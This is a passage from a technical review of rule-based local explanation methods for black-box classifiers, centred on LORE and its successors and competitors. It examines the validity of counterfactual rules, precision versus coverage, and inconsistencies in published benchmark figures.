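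The precision of 0.772 may itself be wrong, because it conflicts with the fidelity of 0.992 reported in the same paper. A rule that covers 74% of a neighborhood and is wrong about 23% of those records is wrong about 17% of the whole neighborhood. The rule is a path in the tree, so the tree makes the same errors, and its fidelity should be no higher than about 0.83. Averages over many instances do not have to multiply exactly, but a gap this large would require the imprecise rules to cover almost no records, and the reported standard deviations seem too small for that. The appendix also gives LORE_sa a precision of 0.96 on Adult, 0.98 on the FICO credit data, and 1.00 on COMPAS and German credit. If each dataset counted equally, the other six would have to average only 0.63. LORE_sa's precision could therefore be much higher than 0.772, and the claim that it beats Anchors could be right. Until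 someone recomputes the figure, it is poor evidence for or against merging.

The coverage figures have a different problem, because the definition changed between the papers. The 2018 paper measured coverage as the share of the real people being explained who matched a rule. LORE scored higher than Anchors on all datasets, and the comparison was fair because both methods were tested on the same people. The 2022 paper measured coverage as the share of each method's own neighborhood that matched the rule. In a balanced neighborhood, half the records have the instance's class, so a perfectly precise rule can cover at most 50%. LORE's 0.492 is therefore almost the maximum, but it is a share of records that LORE generated close to the instance. Anchors draws from a much wider population, so its 28% coverage could include far more real applicants.

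Guidotti and colleagues combine precision and coverage by taking their harmonic mean, which is 0.694 for LORE_sa, 0.657 for LORE and 0.433 for Anchors. This is a poor summary for balanced neighborhoods. A perfect rule, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5, scores 0.667. A rule with no conditions explains nothing but gets the same score, because its precision is 0.5 and its coverage is 1.

The average precision of Anchors, 0.912, is below the 95% that its search is supposed to ensure. Perhaps the records used for scoring differed from those used in the search, or the search sometimes failed to find a good enough rule. Guidotti and colleagues do not discuss it. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained better results in their own experiments, in which they found anchors for one set of people and tested them on another:

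| Dataset | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96% | 8–11% |
| Recidivism | 93–96% | 1–7% |
| Lending Club | 97–100% | 17–29% |

The ranges cover three black boxes. They are stronger evidence than any precision score in the LORE papers because they come from real records that played no part in the search. They also show that high precision can come with low coverage, since a typical anchor on the recidivism data applies to fewer than one person in ten. The LORE papers never report how often a factual rule is right about the real people who match it. LORE's wider coverage in 2018 is an advantage only if the rules remain correct for those people, many of whom may be far from the instance the tree was fitted around.

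### Choosing between the two

Anchors is better suited to helping people predict what the black box will do in other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on 26 people with some training in machine learning, who had to predict a classifier's decisions or answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for the Adult data, participants made predictions in only 43% of cases, but all of those predictions were correct. With one LIME explanation, they made predictions in 89% of cases, got 68% of those right, and took about twice as long. The advantage was less consistent on other datasets. On the recidivism data, about 98% of predictions were correct after one explanation of either kind, and LIME users made predictions more than twice as often. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues left user experiments with LORE to future work.

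A collection of anchors is less dependable than a single one. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it unlikely that two anchors with different predictions would apply to the same person. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) tested this by repeating their setup on the same three datasets with four kinds of model, generating an anchor for every validation record. It found conflicting anchors in every combination of dataset and model, most often for logistic regression and least often for random forests. Anyone who combines anchors to describe the whole classifier therefore has to check for conflicts.

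LORE is a better choice than Anchors for a person who wants a different decision, or for an auditor who wants to know where the classifier's decision changes near a particular case. It also handles borderline cases better, because it searches for a nearby decision boundary, while anchors become long and narrow in such cases. However, the thresholds in LORE's counterfactual rules are estimates, and crossing one may not change the black box's decision even when fidelity on the neighborhood is high.

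## Do the counterfactual rules hold for the black box?

Each of LORE's counterfactual rules holds for the surrogate tree because it is one of the tree's paths. But the lender's software makes the loan decision, so a suggested change is valid only if it also changes the software's decision. In the original LORE experiments, this happened only a little more than half the time.

### How a suggestion can fall short

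Suppose the software grants loans to young clerks with an income above 930. In the neighborhood of a clerk who earns 800, the highest denied income is 870 and the lowest granted one is 950. A tree that splits midway between them, at 910, classifies every generated record correctly, so its fidelity is perfect. LORE makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule "income > 910" and suggests an income of 911. The software would still deny the loan at that income because it is below 930.

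The same suggestion would have worked if the software had switched at 890, and nothing in the neighborhood distinguishes the two cases. If the real boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, half of such suggestions fail. Merging several trees, as LORE_sa does, makes the threshold steadier but doesn't solve the problem, because a good central estimate of the boundary is still too low about half the time. A suggestion with two numerical thresholds can fail at either one. Changes to categorical features, such as a different job, are safer in this respect because they have no threshold to miss.

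### The 2018 results

Guidotti and colleagues reported two measures for the counterfactual side of LORE. The first, c-hit, is how often the tree and the black box agree on the counterfactual instance, the altered record that LORE constructs from a rule. The second, cl-fidelity, is their agreement on all the generated records that match the counterfactual rules, measured by the F1-score. The averages for LORE and the alternative neighborhoods were:

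| Neighborhood | c-hit | cl-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic (LORE) | 0.588 | 0.756 |
| 100 nearest test records | 0.349 | 0.583 |
| Nearest plus random records | 0.494 | 0.712 |
| The same, thinned out | 0.501 | 0.708 |
| The same, balanced by duplication | 0.491 | 0.733 |

LORE's c-hit of 0.588 means that the black box gave about 41% of the altered records a different class from the one the tree predicted. C-hit is slightly different from validity because the tree misclassified the original instance in about 4% of cases. In those cases, the tree and the black box can agree on the altered record even though the black box never changed its decision. The share of valid suggestions could therefore differ from 0.588 by up to four percentage points.

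LORE still did better than the alternatives, and its genetic search had the clearest advantage on c-hit. Duplicating records to balance the classes brought random neighborhoods close to LORE on the factual rule, but their c-hit was only 0.491. The genetic search narrows the gap around the boundary by generating new records there, which duplicating existing records doesn't do.

The average cl-fidelity of 0.756 is surprisingly low for a tree that agrees with the black box on over 99% of the neighborhood. Its standard deviation is 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.43 for scores with this average, so the agreement must usually be either nearly perfect or close to zero. The median was high, above the 90th percentile of the alternatives. The average may be low because LORE selects the paths with the fewest failed conditions, however few records they contain. A leaf with only three records can supply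 the counterfactual rule, and if the tree disagrees with the black box on all three, its overall fidelity hardly changes. Alternatively, trees without a counterfactual rule may have counted as zero.

The counterfactual rules agree with the black box more often across the whole region than on the counterfactual instance. This would be expected if many rules are wrong only at the region's edge, where LORE places its counterfactual instances.

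### What LORE_sa's check repairs

LORE_sa shows the user only the counterfactual instances that pass its check on the black box, so every instance shown is valid. The check takes one query per instance, which adds negligible computation to generating the neighborhoods.

Withholding the instance does not change the rule. The clerk would still read that an income above 910 leads to a loan, but without a concrete example. Guidotti and colleagues also give no failure rate in their tables, so a reader cannot tell how often LORE_sa withholds an instance.

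When a check fails, LORE_sa could keep searching. For the clerk, it could try incomes of 920, 930 and 940 until the software grants the loan, which would usually take only a few queries. It could also use the records in the neighborhood, which the black box has already labeled. The granted record with an income of 950, for example, is a valid counterfactual. Such a record may differ from the clerk in more features than necessary, but resetting the extra features to the clerk's values and querying again would show which of them matter.

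### Number of changes, distance and plausibility

The 2022 paper does report how demanding the suggestions are. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE_sa with a method that searches for altered records by stochastic optimization. In each cell below, the first number is the average number of counterfactuals per person, and the second is the average number of changes that each requires:

| Dataset | Optimization | LORE_sa | LORE_sa with constraints |
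|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.6 / 3.8 | 2.9 / 1.3 | 1.8 / 2.2 |
| Bank | 3.5 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| Churn | 8.4 / 5.8 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.3 |
| COMPAS | 5.2 / 2.9 | 3.5 / 1.1 | 1.8 / 1.3 |

The constraints fix features such as age, race and sex. On Adult they raise the number of changes from 1.3 to 2.2, still well below the optimization method's 3.8. On Bank they slightly increase the number of rules. This can happen when the constraints exclude a single rule with one change, leaving several rules tied for the lowest count with two changes each.

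The comparison favors LORE_sa because its numbers describe rules, which only have to change the tree's decision. If flipping the black box's decision takes a second change, the table doesn't show it. The optimization method tends to change numerical values in ways that make little sense. For one defendant, it suggested an age of 17.31 and, elsewhere in the same explanation, 4.34 prior arrests.

A second comparison concerns the altered records themselves and includes a brute-force search. It measures how far each record is from the original instance and from the most similar real record. It also gives an outlier score from an isolation forest, a method that judges a record unusual if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Lower is better in every column:

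| Method | Distance from instance | Distance from nearest real record | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | 0.170 | 0.166 | 1.074 |
| Brute force | 0.056 | 0.067 | 1.221 |
| LORE_sa | 0.093 | 0.026 | 1.007 |
| LORE_sa without merging | 0.111 | 0.019 | 1.060 |

Brute force finds the closest alternatives, but those from LORE_sa look more like real people. One reason may be that LORE_sa usually changes only one or two features of a real record. These averages could also overstate LORE_sa's performance if they exclude the instances it withheld. Those instances would probably be the harder ones, and we can't tell how many there were without a failure rate.

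### Swapping values between real cases

*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) describes RaMiCo, which finds its rules without fitting a surrogate. The method starts from pairs of real records in different classes, such as a denied and a granted applicant. It copies one value at a time, such as the income or the job, from the granted applicant to the denied one and queries the black box after each swap. If the decision changes, it stores the swap. It selects the pairs in three ways: close to the decision boundary, from the most typical members of each class, and at random.

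RaMiCo then averages the stored swaps that involve the same feature and the same change of class. In the paper's example, three swaps changed the class by raising age from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33. Averaging them gives the rule that the class changes when age rises from about 30 to about 35.3. To explain an individual case, RaMiCo retrieves the stored swaps from the most similar real records, averages them in the same way, and applies all the resulting changes together.

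Querying the black box confirmed each of the three swaps, but no query tested the averaged age of 35.3. The person aged 32 changed class when their age was set to 38, but might not have at 35.3. Averaging therefore brings back some of the uncertainty that the queries had removed.

Gagliardi and colleagues compared RaMiCo with LORE and with a single surrogate tree for the whole dataset. Riccardo Guidotti, LORE's lead author, is one of the paper's four authors. They call their main measure fidelity, but it is really validity, the percentage of cases in which applying the suggested changes gives the promised class. They trained a neural network and XGBoost, a boosted ensemble of trees, on each of five datasets:

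| Dataset | RaMiCo, network | LORE, network | Tree, network | RaMiCo, XGBoost | LORE, XGBoost | Tree, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 67.1 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 82.2 | 70.4 | 59.5 |
| Bulk | 83.4 | 61.6 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 58.5 | 73.6 |
| Car Evaluation | 80.9 | 69.6 | 91.8 | 80.8 | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| Res | 94.3 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 72.3 | 87.5 |
| Telco | 45.2 | 36.6 | 42.8 | 49.5 | 44.1 | 42.6 |

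Bulk and Res contain a few hundred records each from a manufacturer of machines that process tissue paper, and Telco is about customers leaving a telephone company. RaMiCo scored higher than LORE in all ten combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one, XGBoost on Telco. RaMiCo averaged 73.7%, the single tree 70.2% and LORE 61.3%. The single tree beat LORE in seven of the ten combinations, although LORE builds a separate explanation for every case.

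LORE's 61.3% also helps fill the gap in the 2022 paper. Gagliardi and colleagues cite and describe LORE_sa, the version with merged trees. Their test applied each of its rules to the instance and queried the black box, so it appears to have included suggestions that LORE_sa's own check would withhold. The result is close to the 2018 c-hit of 0.588, though the datasets and black boxes were mostly different. Without a check, roughly four in ten of LORE's suggestions seem to fail, and the newer version seems little better than the old one.

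RaMiCo's lead over LORE is harder to interpret, because the test doesn't penalize changing more than necessary. LORE moves a feature just past the tree's threshold, while RaMiCo moves it to an average of values from real people in the other class, which may be far beyond the boundary and so more likely to change the decision. Gagliardi and colleagues report the length of the rules, on which RaMiCo also does best, but not the distance between the original and the altered record. They note that retrieving more swaps raises the score, because the method then makes more changes at once. They also ran the test on the black box's training data, where RaMiCo finds its pairs.

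RaMiCo has the advantage of doing most of its work only once. With ten records from each class and ten partners for each, its three ways of selecting pairs would take at most 8,400 queries on Adult's 14 features, and the stored swaps can then be reused for everyone. But unlike LORE, it needs real records. It also misses decisions that change only when two features change together. When the model was itself a decision tree, RaMiCo's rules matched at most 39% of the leaves on Adult and 46% on Telco, compared with 94% on Res.

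### What it takes to validate a whole rule

A valid counterfactual instance confirms a rule at one point. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, define what it means for the rule itself to be valid. Their method, T-CREx, requires that

P(x ∈ R) ≥ ρ and P(f(x) ∈ Y* | x ∈ R) ≥ τ

where R is the region that the rule describes, f is the black box, Y* is the set of desired outcomes, and x is a realistic input. These are minimum levels of coverage and precision. With ρ = 0.02 and τ = 0.9, for example, a rule tested on 1,000 real applicants has to match at least 20 of them, and the black box must grant loans to at least 90% of those it matches.

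T-CREx fits one or more trees to real inputs labeled by the black box. It treats every node, not just the leaves, as a candidate rule and keeps the largest regions that meet both requirements. For each person it then chooses the rule with the fewest changes, as LORE does, but breaks ties in favor of the rule that matches more people. The first requirement would exclude a three-record leaf of the kind that may explain LORE's low cl-fidelity. Bewley and colleagues estimate precision on the same data they use to grow the trees, so the estimates are probably somewhat optimistic. Anyone with real records that LORE has not used could easily apply the two requirements to its rules.

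A rule with 90% precision still allows exceptions. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) set a stricter standard for factual rules called global consistency, which requires every possible record that matches the rule to get the same bad outcome. Checking every such record is infeasible. If each feature has N possible values, a rule that fixes 10 of 34 features leaves N²⁴ combinations to test.

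They solve this by searching for an exception. They use a program that finds counterfactuals to look for a granted loan among the records that match the rule. If the program finds one, the rule is wrong; otherwise, they accept the rule.

The reasoning relies on a duality between rules and counterfactuals. If a rule guarantees denial, then every counterfactual, meaning an altered version of the application that the software grants, must break at least one of the rule's conditions. Otherwise the software would have denied it.

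Geng and colleagues use this to build rules as well as to test them. In their example, the bank has denied a loan to a 50-year-old with 4 open accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The candidate rule is "age ≤ 50 and accounts ≥ 4". The search finds two approved versions of the application that still match it:

| Approved version | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|
| 5 accounts, income 900 | accounts ≤ 4, income ≤ 500 |
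| income 600, debt 2,000 | income ≤ 500, debt ≥ 10,000 |

The rule needs at least one condition from each row. Adding "income ≤ 500" covers both rows. Adding both "accounts ≤ 4" and "debt ≥ 10,000" also works, but makes the rule longer. The program repeats the search on each extended rule until it finds no more exceptions.

The duality means that correct rules and correct counterfactuals constrain each other, but whether a particular rule is correct depends on how thorough the search is. Geng and colleagues found no exceptions to the rules from their two search-based methods when the classifier was a decision tree. With neural networks, they found exceptions to between 1% and 23% of the rules, which they attribute to the instability of the search program. They used the same program to build and evaluate the rules, so these figures would not include exceptions that it consistently misses.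 They also found exceptions to about 87% of the rules from Anchors. However, a single exception is enough to fail the test, and Anchors aims for a precision of 95%, so a rule can fail and still meet that target.

For LORE, the duality holds automatically inside the tree, because every counterfactual path breaks some condition of the factual rule. LORE's counterfactual instances therefore can never reveal an error in the factual rule, since none of them satisfies it. Finding such an error takes a separate search for granted loans among the records that match the rule. A counterfactual rule could be tested in a similar way, by searching for denied loans among the records that match it. In the clerk's case, testing an income of 920 would be enough.

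### Valid changes without support in the data

A suggestion can also be valid but still be a poor explanation. Through an accident of training, a random forest might deny loans at incomes of 900 and 920 but grant them at 910. The clerk could get a loan with an income of exactly 910, but the explanation wouldn't reflect anything the software had learned about borrowers. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes this risk to classifiers that overfit their training data or generalize too far beyond it.

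Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. To test this, they generate many points around the instance and link nearby points of the other class. A counterfactual passes if a chain of these links connects it to such a training record. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket, like the one around an income of 910, has no such chain.

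They found unjustified counterfactuals near 29% to 81% of the instances, depending on the dataset and classifier. The problem was worst on the recidivism data, where on average 27% of the nearby points of the other class had no connection to a real record. They then selected the instances for which this share was at least 25% and tested three methods on them, with LORE modified to return altered records instead of rules. The shares of justified counterfactuals were:

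| Dataset and black box | LORE | HCLS | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Half-moons, random forest | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Boston housing, SVM | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Boston housing, random forest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Recidivism, random forest | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

HCLS looks for the altered record with the most confident classification within a set distance, and Growing Spheres looks for the closest one. LORE had or tied for the best score on every dataset. Laugel and colleagues suggest this is because LORE minimizes the number of changed features rather than the distance, so its altered records tend to be farther away, beyond the small pockets. A tree may also be too coarse to reproduce a pocket that contains only a few generated records.

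However, the test may have been too easy for LORE. The test checks whether the altered record is linked to real records of whatever class the black box gives it. If LORE's suggestion fails to change the class, the altered record will probably be close to many real records of the original class and count as justified. Laugel and colleagues do not say whether they removed such failures, which made up about 40% of LORE's suggestions in the inventors' own test. The score for Iris is also doubtful, because the average risk there was so low that few instances, if any, should have qualified.

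LORE_sa's distance to the nearest real record only partly addresses this criticism. A record in an isolated pocket can be very close to a real applicant whom the software denied, and the distance ignores the applicant's class. T-CREx's minimum coverage is a better safeguard, since a region that contains many real people with the desired outcome is unlikely to be an isolated pocket.

Relying on real data alone has the opposite weakness, because the model might not give the suggestions the desired label. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points this out about a method that works directly from the training data. Piaggesi and colleagues combine real data with a surrogate tree. They extract counterfactual rules from the tree, much as LORE does, and show the user real training cases that meet the rules' conditions, so a loan applicant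 could see an actual person who meets them. Piaggesi and colleagues choose these cases by the tree's prediction, so confirming that the person would get the loan still requires a query to the black box.

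## Tests with known answers and comparisons by other groups

Nobody can check whether an explanation of a real black box names the right features, because nobody knows which features those are. To test an explanation method, researchers therefore build a classifier they can read and hide its internals from the method. Other research groups have compared LORE with their own methods, often on data that LORE did not generate.

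### Explaining a classifier that is already understood

In 2022 Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE_sa on classifiers trained on 1,400 synthetic datasets. Half of the classifiers were sets of rules taken from a decision tree. The other half were linear, meaning they add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The datasets had 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 features. At most 31 features determined the class, and the rest were random noise. Each dataset had 10,000 records, and the methods had to explain 1,000 of them.

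For a rule-based classifier, the correct explanation is the rule that the record matches. For a linear one, it is the gradient at the nearest decision boundary, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the named features that are correct, and R is the share of the correct features that the explanation names.

LORE_sa scored higher than LIME, SHAP and the other methods on datasets with up to 16 features. With 32 or more, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP on the rule-based classifiers and slightly worse on the linear ones.

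The scoring may explain part of this decline. Suppose 20 of 32 features matter to a linear classifier. A rule that names five of them and no others has P = 1 and R = 0.25, so it scores 0.40. A method that lists all 32 features has P = 0.625 and R = 1, so it scores 0.77. Short rules therefore lose points on linear classifiers with many relevant features, even when they contain no mistakes. On the rule-based classifiers, LORE_sa has an advantage because its surrogate is also a tree. This score, like the stability scores, ignores thresholds.

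Piaggesi and colleagues did score the thresholds when they tested their own method, ILLUME, on similar rule-based classifiers with 4 to 64 features. A threshold v whose correct value is v* scores 1 / (1 + (v − v*)²), and a threshold that appears in only one of the two rules scores zero. The best method was a single decision tree fitted to the whole dataset. ILLUME came second when there were 16 or more features, so LORE was third at best. Piaggesi and colleagues point out that the single tree did well partly because it resembles the trees that supplied the correct rules. LORE also fits trees to the original features, but it still did worse. Scores were generally low. Even ILLUME recovered few of the true thresholds, scoring 0.24 with 16 relevant features and 0.17 after 48 noise features were added.

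### Diagonal boundaries

Linear classifiers are also hard for LORE, regardless of how explanations are scored, because its trees test one feature at a time. Suppose the lender's software grants a loan if an applicant's income minus debt payments is more than 500. On a plot of income against payments, the boundary is a diagonal line. The tree can split the plot only horizontally and vertically, so it has to approximate the line with a staircase.

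A staircase needs many steps to approximate a diagonal boundary closely. If the boundary is the diagonal of a square, and a tree cuts the square into n equal strips with one threshold in each, the staircase misclassifies 1/(4n) of the square. The error is 5% with 5 strips (10 leaves) and 1% with 25 strips (50 leaves).

LORE needs fewer steps because it covers only a small area, but its rules can still be misleading. An applicant with an income of 800 and payments of 400 has 400 left over, so the software denies the loan. A tree might give the rule "income > 900 and payments ≤ 450" for approval. This rule wrongly predicts approval for someone with an income of 910 and payments of 450, who has only 460 left. It also leaves out an option, since the applicant could get the loan by earning 60 more and paying 50 less.

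An oblique split is a condition on a weighted sum of features, such as "income − payments > 500", and it describes this boundary exactly. In a footnote, Guidotti and colleagues note that LORE_sa's definitions allow such conditions, but the tree algorithms they use produce only one-feature splits. Oblique splits would also complicate the counterfactuals. The applicant fails only one condition here, but counting failed conditions doesn't determine whether to change income, payments or both.

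### EXPLAN and the precision of rules on real people

Rasouli and Yu, in *EXPLAN*, kept LORE's tree algorithm and changed the way of generating the neighborhood. Their 2020 method has four steps:

1. Draw 3,000 random records from the distribution of the training data and query the black box about them. Fit a random forest to the answers and estimate how much each feature contributes to each prediction. Where a record differs from the instance in a feature but the contribution is about the same, copy the instance's value. This moves records closer to the instance while mostly preserving the differences that matter.
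2. Within each class, split the records into two clusters and keep the one closest to the instance. Repeat until another split would leave fewer than 250 records.
3. Balance the classes with SMOTE, a standard technique that creates new records on the line between two existing ones.
4. Fit the tree and extract the factual rule. EXPLAN does not provide counterfactual rules.

Rasouli and Yu tested the method on the Adult, German credit and COMPAS datasets with three black boxes each. Most usefully, they measured how often a factual rule is right about real records near the instance, which the LORE papers do not report. The averages were:

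| Measure | EXPLAN | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on real neighbors | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Similarity of rules over five runs | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Conditions in the rule | 3.08 | 1.78 | 2.35 |
| Seconds per explanation | 1.99 | 5.51 | 0.45 |

LORE's trees had an average fidelity of 0.98 on the generated records, but its rules were the least precise on real people in all nine combinations of dataset and black box. The rules also had the widest coverage. A rule with fewer than two conditions applies to many people, and in this test such a rule was wrong about roughly 15% of the neighbors it covered.

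A likely cause is the lack of variety in LORE's neighborhoods. Rasouli and Yu measured how unevenly the variation in a neighborhood is spread over the features, where a high score means a few features account for most of it. On the German data, LORE scored about 2.3, while EXPLAN and Anchors scored about 0.5. This is consistent with LORE's genetic search, which does not reward variety. However, a test on real records favors EXPLAN and Anchors, which base their artificial records more directly on real data.

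### LUX and trees grown on real data

*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2023) uses mostly real records. LUX collects the real records from each class that are closest to the instance, then adds records of the instance's own class from just across the boundary. It also adds every dense cluster of real data that overlaps with this selection.

LUX generates artificial records only where the black box is uncertain or the classes are unbalanced. SHAP values guide this step. LUX estimates how the SHAP value of each feature changes with the feature itself, and moves records in the direction that lowers it:

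new value = old value − α × slope

where α is a small step size. The move should bring a record closer to the decision boundary, where records are most informative for the tree. Estimating the slope with a straight line, as LUX does by default, is crude if a feature's effect rises and then falls.

LUX also uses SHAP to choose splits, multiplying each split's information gain (its reduction in entropy) by the feature's SHAP importance. It compares the best ordinary split with an oblique one on the two most important features and uses the one with the higher gain. Oblique splits represent diagonal boundaries easily but can make rules hard to read. For example, one rule in the paper begins with "x2 < 1.00 × x1 + 12.36". Bobek and Nalepa limit oblique splits to two features so that a scatterplot can show them.

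For a counterfactual, LUX looks for the closest record on a path to another class, so it can usually show the user a real case. Its inventors call computing time a major limitation, since every explanation requires SHAP values and clustering as well as a tree.

### Phantom branches

Bobek and Nalepa criticize LORE and EXPLAN for producing phantom branches, paths in the tree that only artificial records follow. For example, the loan tree's path for employers aged 17 or younger is a phantom branch if no real applicant fits that description. The path may describe the software's behavior correctly, but a counterfactual rule based on it gives the applicant a profile to match that no real applicant has.

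On synthetic datasets of increasing size, they counted the paths that no real record in the test set followed. For LORE, the average share of such paths rose from 13% on the ten datasets with the fewest features to 27% on the ten with the most. EXPLAN's share stayed around 17%, and LUX's was close to zero.

The result for LUX is almost guaranteed, because a tree fitted to real data has real records on its paths. The definition is also strict, since a path can be empty just because the test set happens to contain no matching record. LORE's increase with the number of features is more informative. More features allow more combinations of values that never occur together, and LORE's mutation can produce them because it draws each value separately. The figures cover all paths in the tree, so they do not measure how many of the counterfactual rules LORE returns are phantoms.

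### The 57-dataset comparison

The largest comparison involving LORE is also in the LUX paper. Bobek and Nalepa ran four methods on 57 public datasets and ranked them on each. The table gives the mean ranks, where 4 is the best possible and 1 the worst:

| Measure | LUX | EXPLAN | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 3.40 | 2.47 | 2.54 | 1.58 |
| Correct class for the instance | 3.16 | 2.70 | 2.63 | 1.51 |
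| Simplicity | 3.53 | 2.10 | 1.57 | 2.84 |
| Stability across similar instances | 3.31 | 1.31 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Coverage | 2.93 | 1.25 | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| Use of features that SHAP rates as important | 3.51 | 1.96 | 2.84 | 1.68 |

LORE beats Anchors on fidelity, but its rules are more complicated and it is less stable across similar instances. Some differences in rank reflect only tiny differences in score. On the German credit data, for example, LORE's fidelity was 0.81 and LUX's 0.80. Anchors may rank low partly because it sometimes found no rule, and Bobek and Nalepa gave the minimum score to any method that returned no explanation.

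A few of the underlying scores look like placeholders. On four datasets, LORE and EXPLAN both have a fidelity of exactly 0.80 with a standard deviation of zero. Two different methods are very unlikely to get the same score on every instance. Four datasets out of 57 cannot change the mean ranks much, but LORE and EXPLAN are close enough on fidelity that their order means little.

The results for repeated runs contain a more serious error. The summary's row for consistency over repeated runs is identical to its row for agreement with SHAP, including the standard deviations, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The row gives LORE a mean rank of 2.84 and Anchors 1.68, which would clearly favor LORE, but the detailed results, on 46 synthetic datasets, favor Anchors. Anchors was more consistent than LORE on 33 datasets and less consistent on 12, with one tie. The average Jaccard similarity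 of the features used was 0.64 for Anchors and 0.57 for LORE. LORE's average fell from 0.82 on the ten smallest datasets to 0.43 on the ten largest.

### A small test with users

Bobek and Nalepa also tested LUX on 19 people with basic knowledge of data science. Twelve saw the explanations with pictures, and seven saw only text. All participants had to predict the model's output for three instances, and to change a counterfactual so that the model would be more certain of the new class. The two groups did about equally well and took about the same time. The group with pictures rated LUX 3.62 out of 5, and the text-only group rated it 3.57.

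This null result is weak evidence that pictures don't help. With groups of 12 and 7, a test would reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.4 standard deviations. The participants also had trouble with the task because the features had no meaningful names. Several said a realistic setting, such as a loan application, would have made the explanations easier to follow. The study compared two versions of LUX, so it provides no evidence on whether people understand LUX better than LORE, or whether either helps more than no explanation.

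### BARBE and decisions with several reasons

A decision tree gives only one factual rule per instance, but a decision can have several sufficient reasons. A lender might deny anyone with a low income or large debts, and an applicant with both should be told both reasons. *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using BARBE* (Motallebi, Anik and Zaïane) addresses this by replacing the tree with association rules, which describe combinations of values that often occur together with a class.

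BARBE divides continuous features into ranges, perturbs the instance and queries the black box on the perturbed versions. It then uses Fisher's exact test to search for combinations of values that are associated with a class more strongly than chance would explain. It removes redundant rules and shows the user those that apply to the instance. In one example, BARBE gives three rules to explain why a piece of glass was classified as a vehicle window. One uses magnesium, aluminum and calcium, one uses magnesium and potassium, and one uses only potassium. As with Anchors, fixing the ranges beforehand limits how exact the thresholds can be.

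Motallebi and colleagues tested BARBE on 11 datasets, with a decision tree of at most five levels posing as the black box. They discuss LORE but compared BARBE only with LIME and Anchors. Their main score, F0.5, resembles F1 but counts precision more heavily than recall:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

BARBE averaged 0.66, LIME 0.56 and Anchors 0.52, and BARBE won on eight datasets. The choice of score helped BARBE, since its strength was precision while LIME usually had higher recall. The test also left out cases in which BARBE's rules predicted the wrong class, but it included every explanation from Anchors. On a second score, for ranking the features in the right order, LIME averaged slightly higher than BARBE. These results are not direct evidence about LORE, although the problem of multiple reasons applies to LORE too.

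### Guided-LORE and its fuzzy successor

Guided-LORE replaces LORE's genetic algorithm with a systematic search. It starts from the instance and changes one feature at a time by a fixed step up or down, then continues from the closest record it hasn't yet explored. When a change alters the black box's decision, the search has reached the boundary and stops in that direction. For the other class, Guided-LORE repeats the search from the closest real record with a different decision, so unlike LORE it requires a set of real records. The search has no random steps, so it should produce the same neighborhood in every run.

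The inventors of this method extended it in *Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021). A fuzzy attribute has values that apply to a degree, so a distance might be partly "near" and partly "medium". C-LORE-F uses the boundaries between these values to set the size of each step. In their example, a value of 22 moves down to 17.5 or up to 32.5. The upward step is larger because the zone above is wider than the zone below. The user can also mark features as fixed, only increasing or only decreasing. Marking age as only increasing, for example, prevents the search from making an applicant younger.

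These restrictions can lead the tree to split on a feature that the black box ignores. If the applicant is a man and the closest person with a loan is a woman, all the records in the first half of the neighborhood are of men and all those in the second half are of women. The tree could then separate the two halves by sex alone.

Maaroof and colleagues compared the three methods on the Adult and German data and on records of diabetic patients at risk of eye disease. The black boxes were a fuzzy random forest and a fuzzy decision tree. The table shows how often the tree agreed with them on the instance (hit) and on the counterfactual instance (c-hit):

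| Black box | Measure | LORE | Guided-LORE | C-LORE-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy random forest | Hit | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzy random forest | C-hit | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | Hit | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | C-hit | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The better search almost eliminated errors on the instance itself but reduced errors on the counterfactuals much less. In every combination, the black box and the tree gave different predictions for at least 42% of the altered records. This suggests that the genetic algorithm is not the main cause of LORE's invalid counterfactuals. Small errors in the tree's thresholds, which all three methods share, are a more likely cause.

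### ILLUME and one model for all instances

ILLUME (Piaggesi et al., 2025) fits a single tree for the whole dataset instead of a new one for every instance. A neural network first computes a matrix of weights W(x) for each instance x. The new features, z = W(x)x, are weighted sums of the original ones. ILLUME trains the network to produce similar weights for similar instances, then fits the tree to the new features. Explaining an instance then takes only one pass through the network and the tree.

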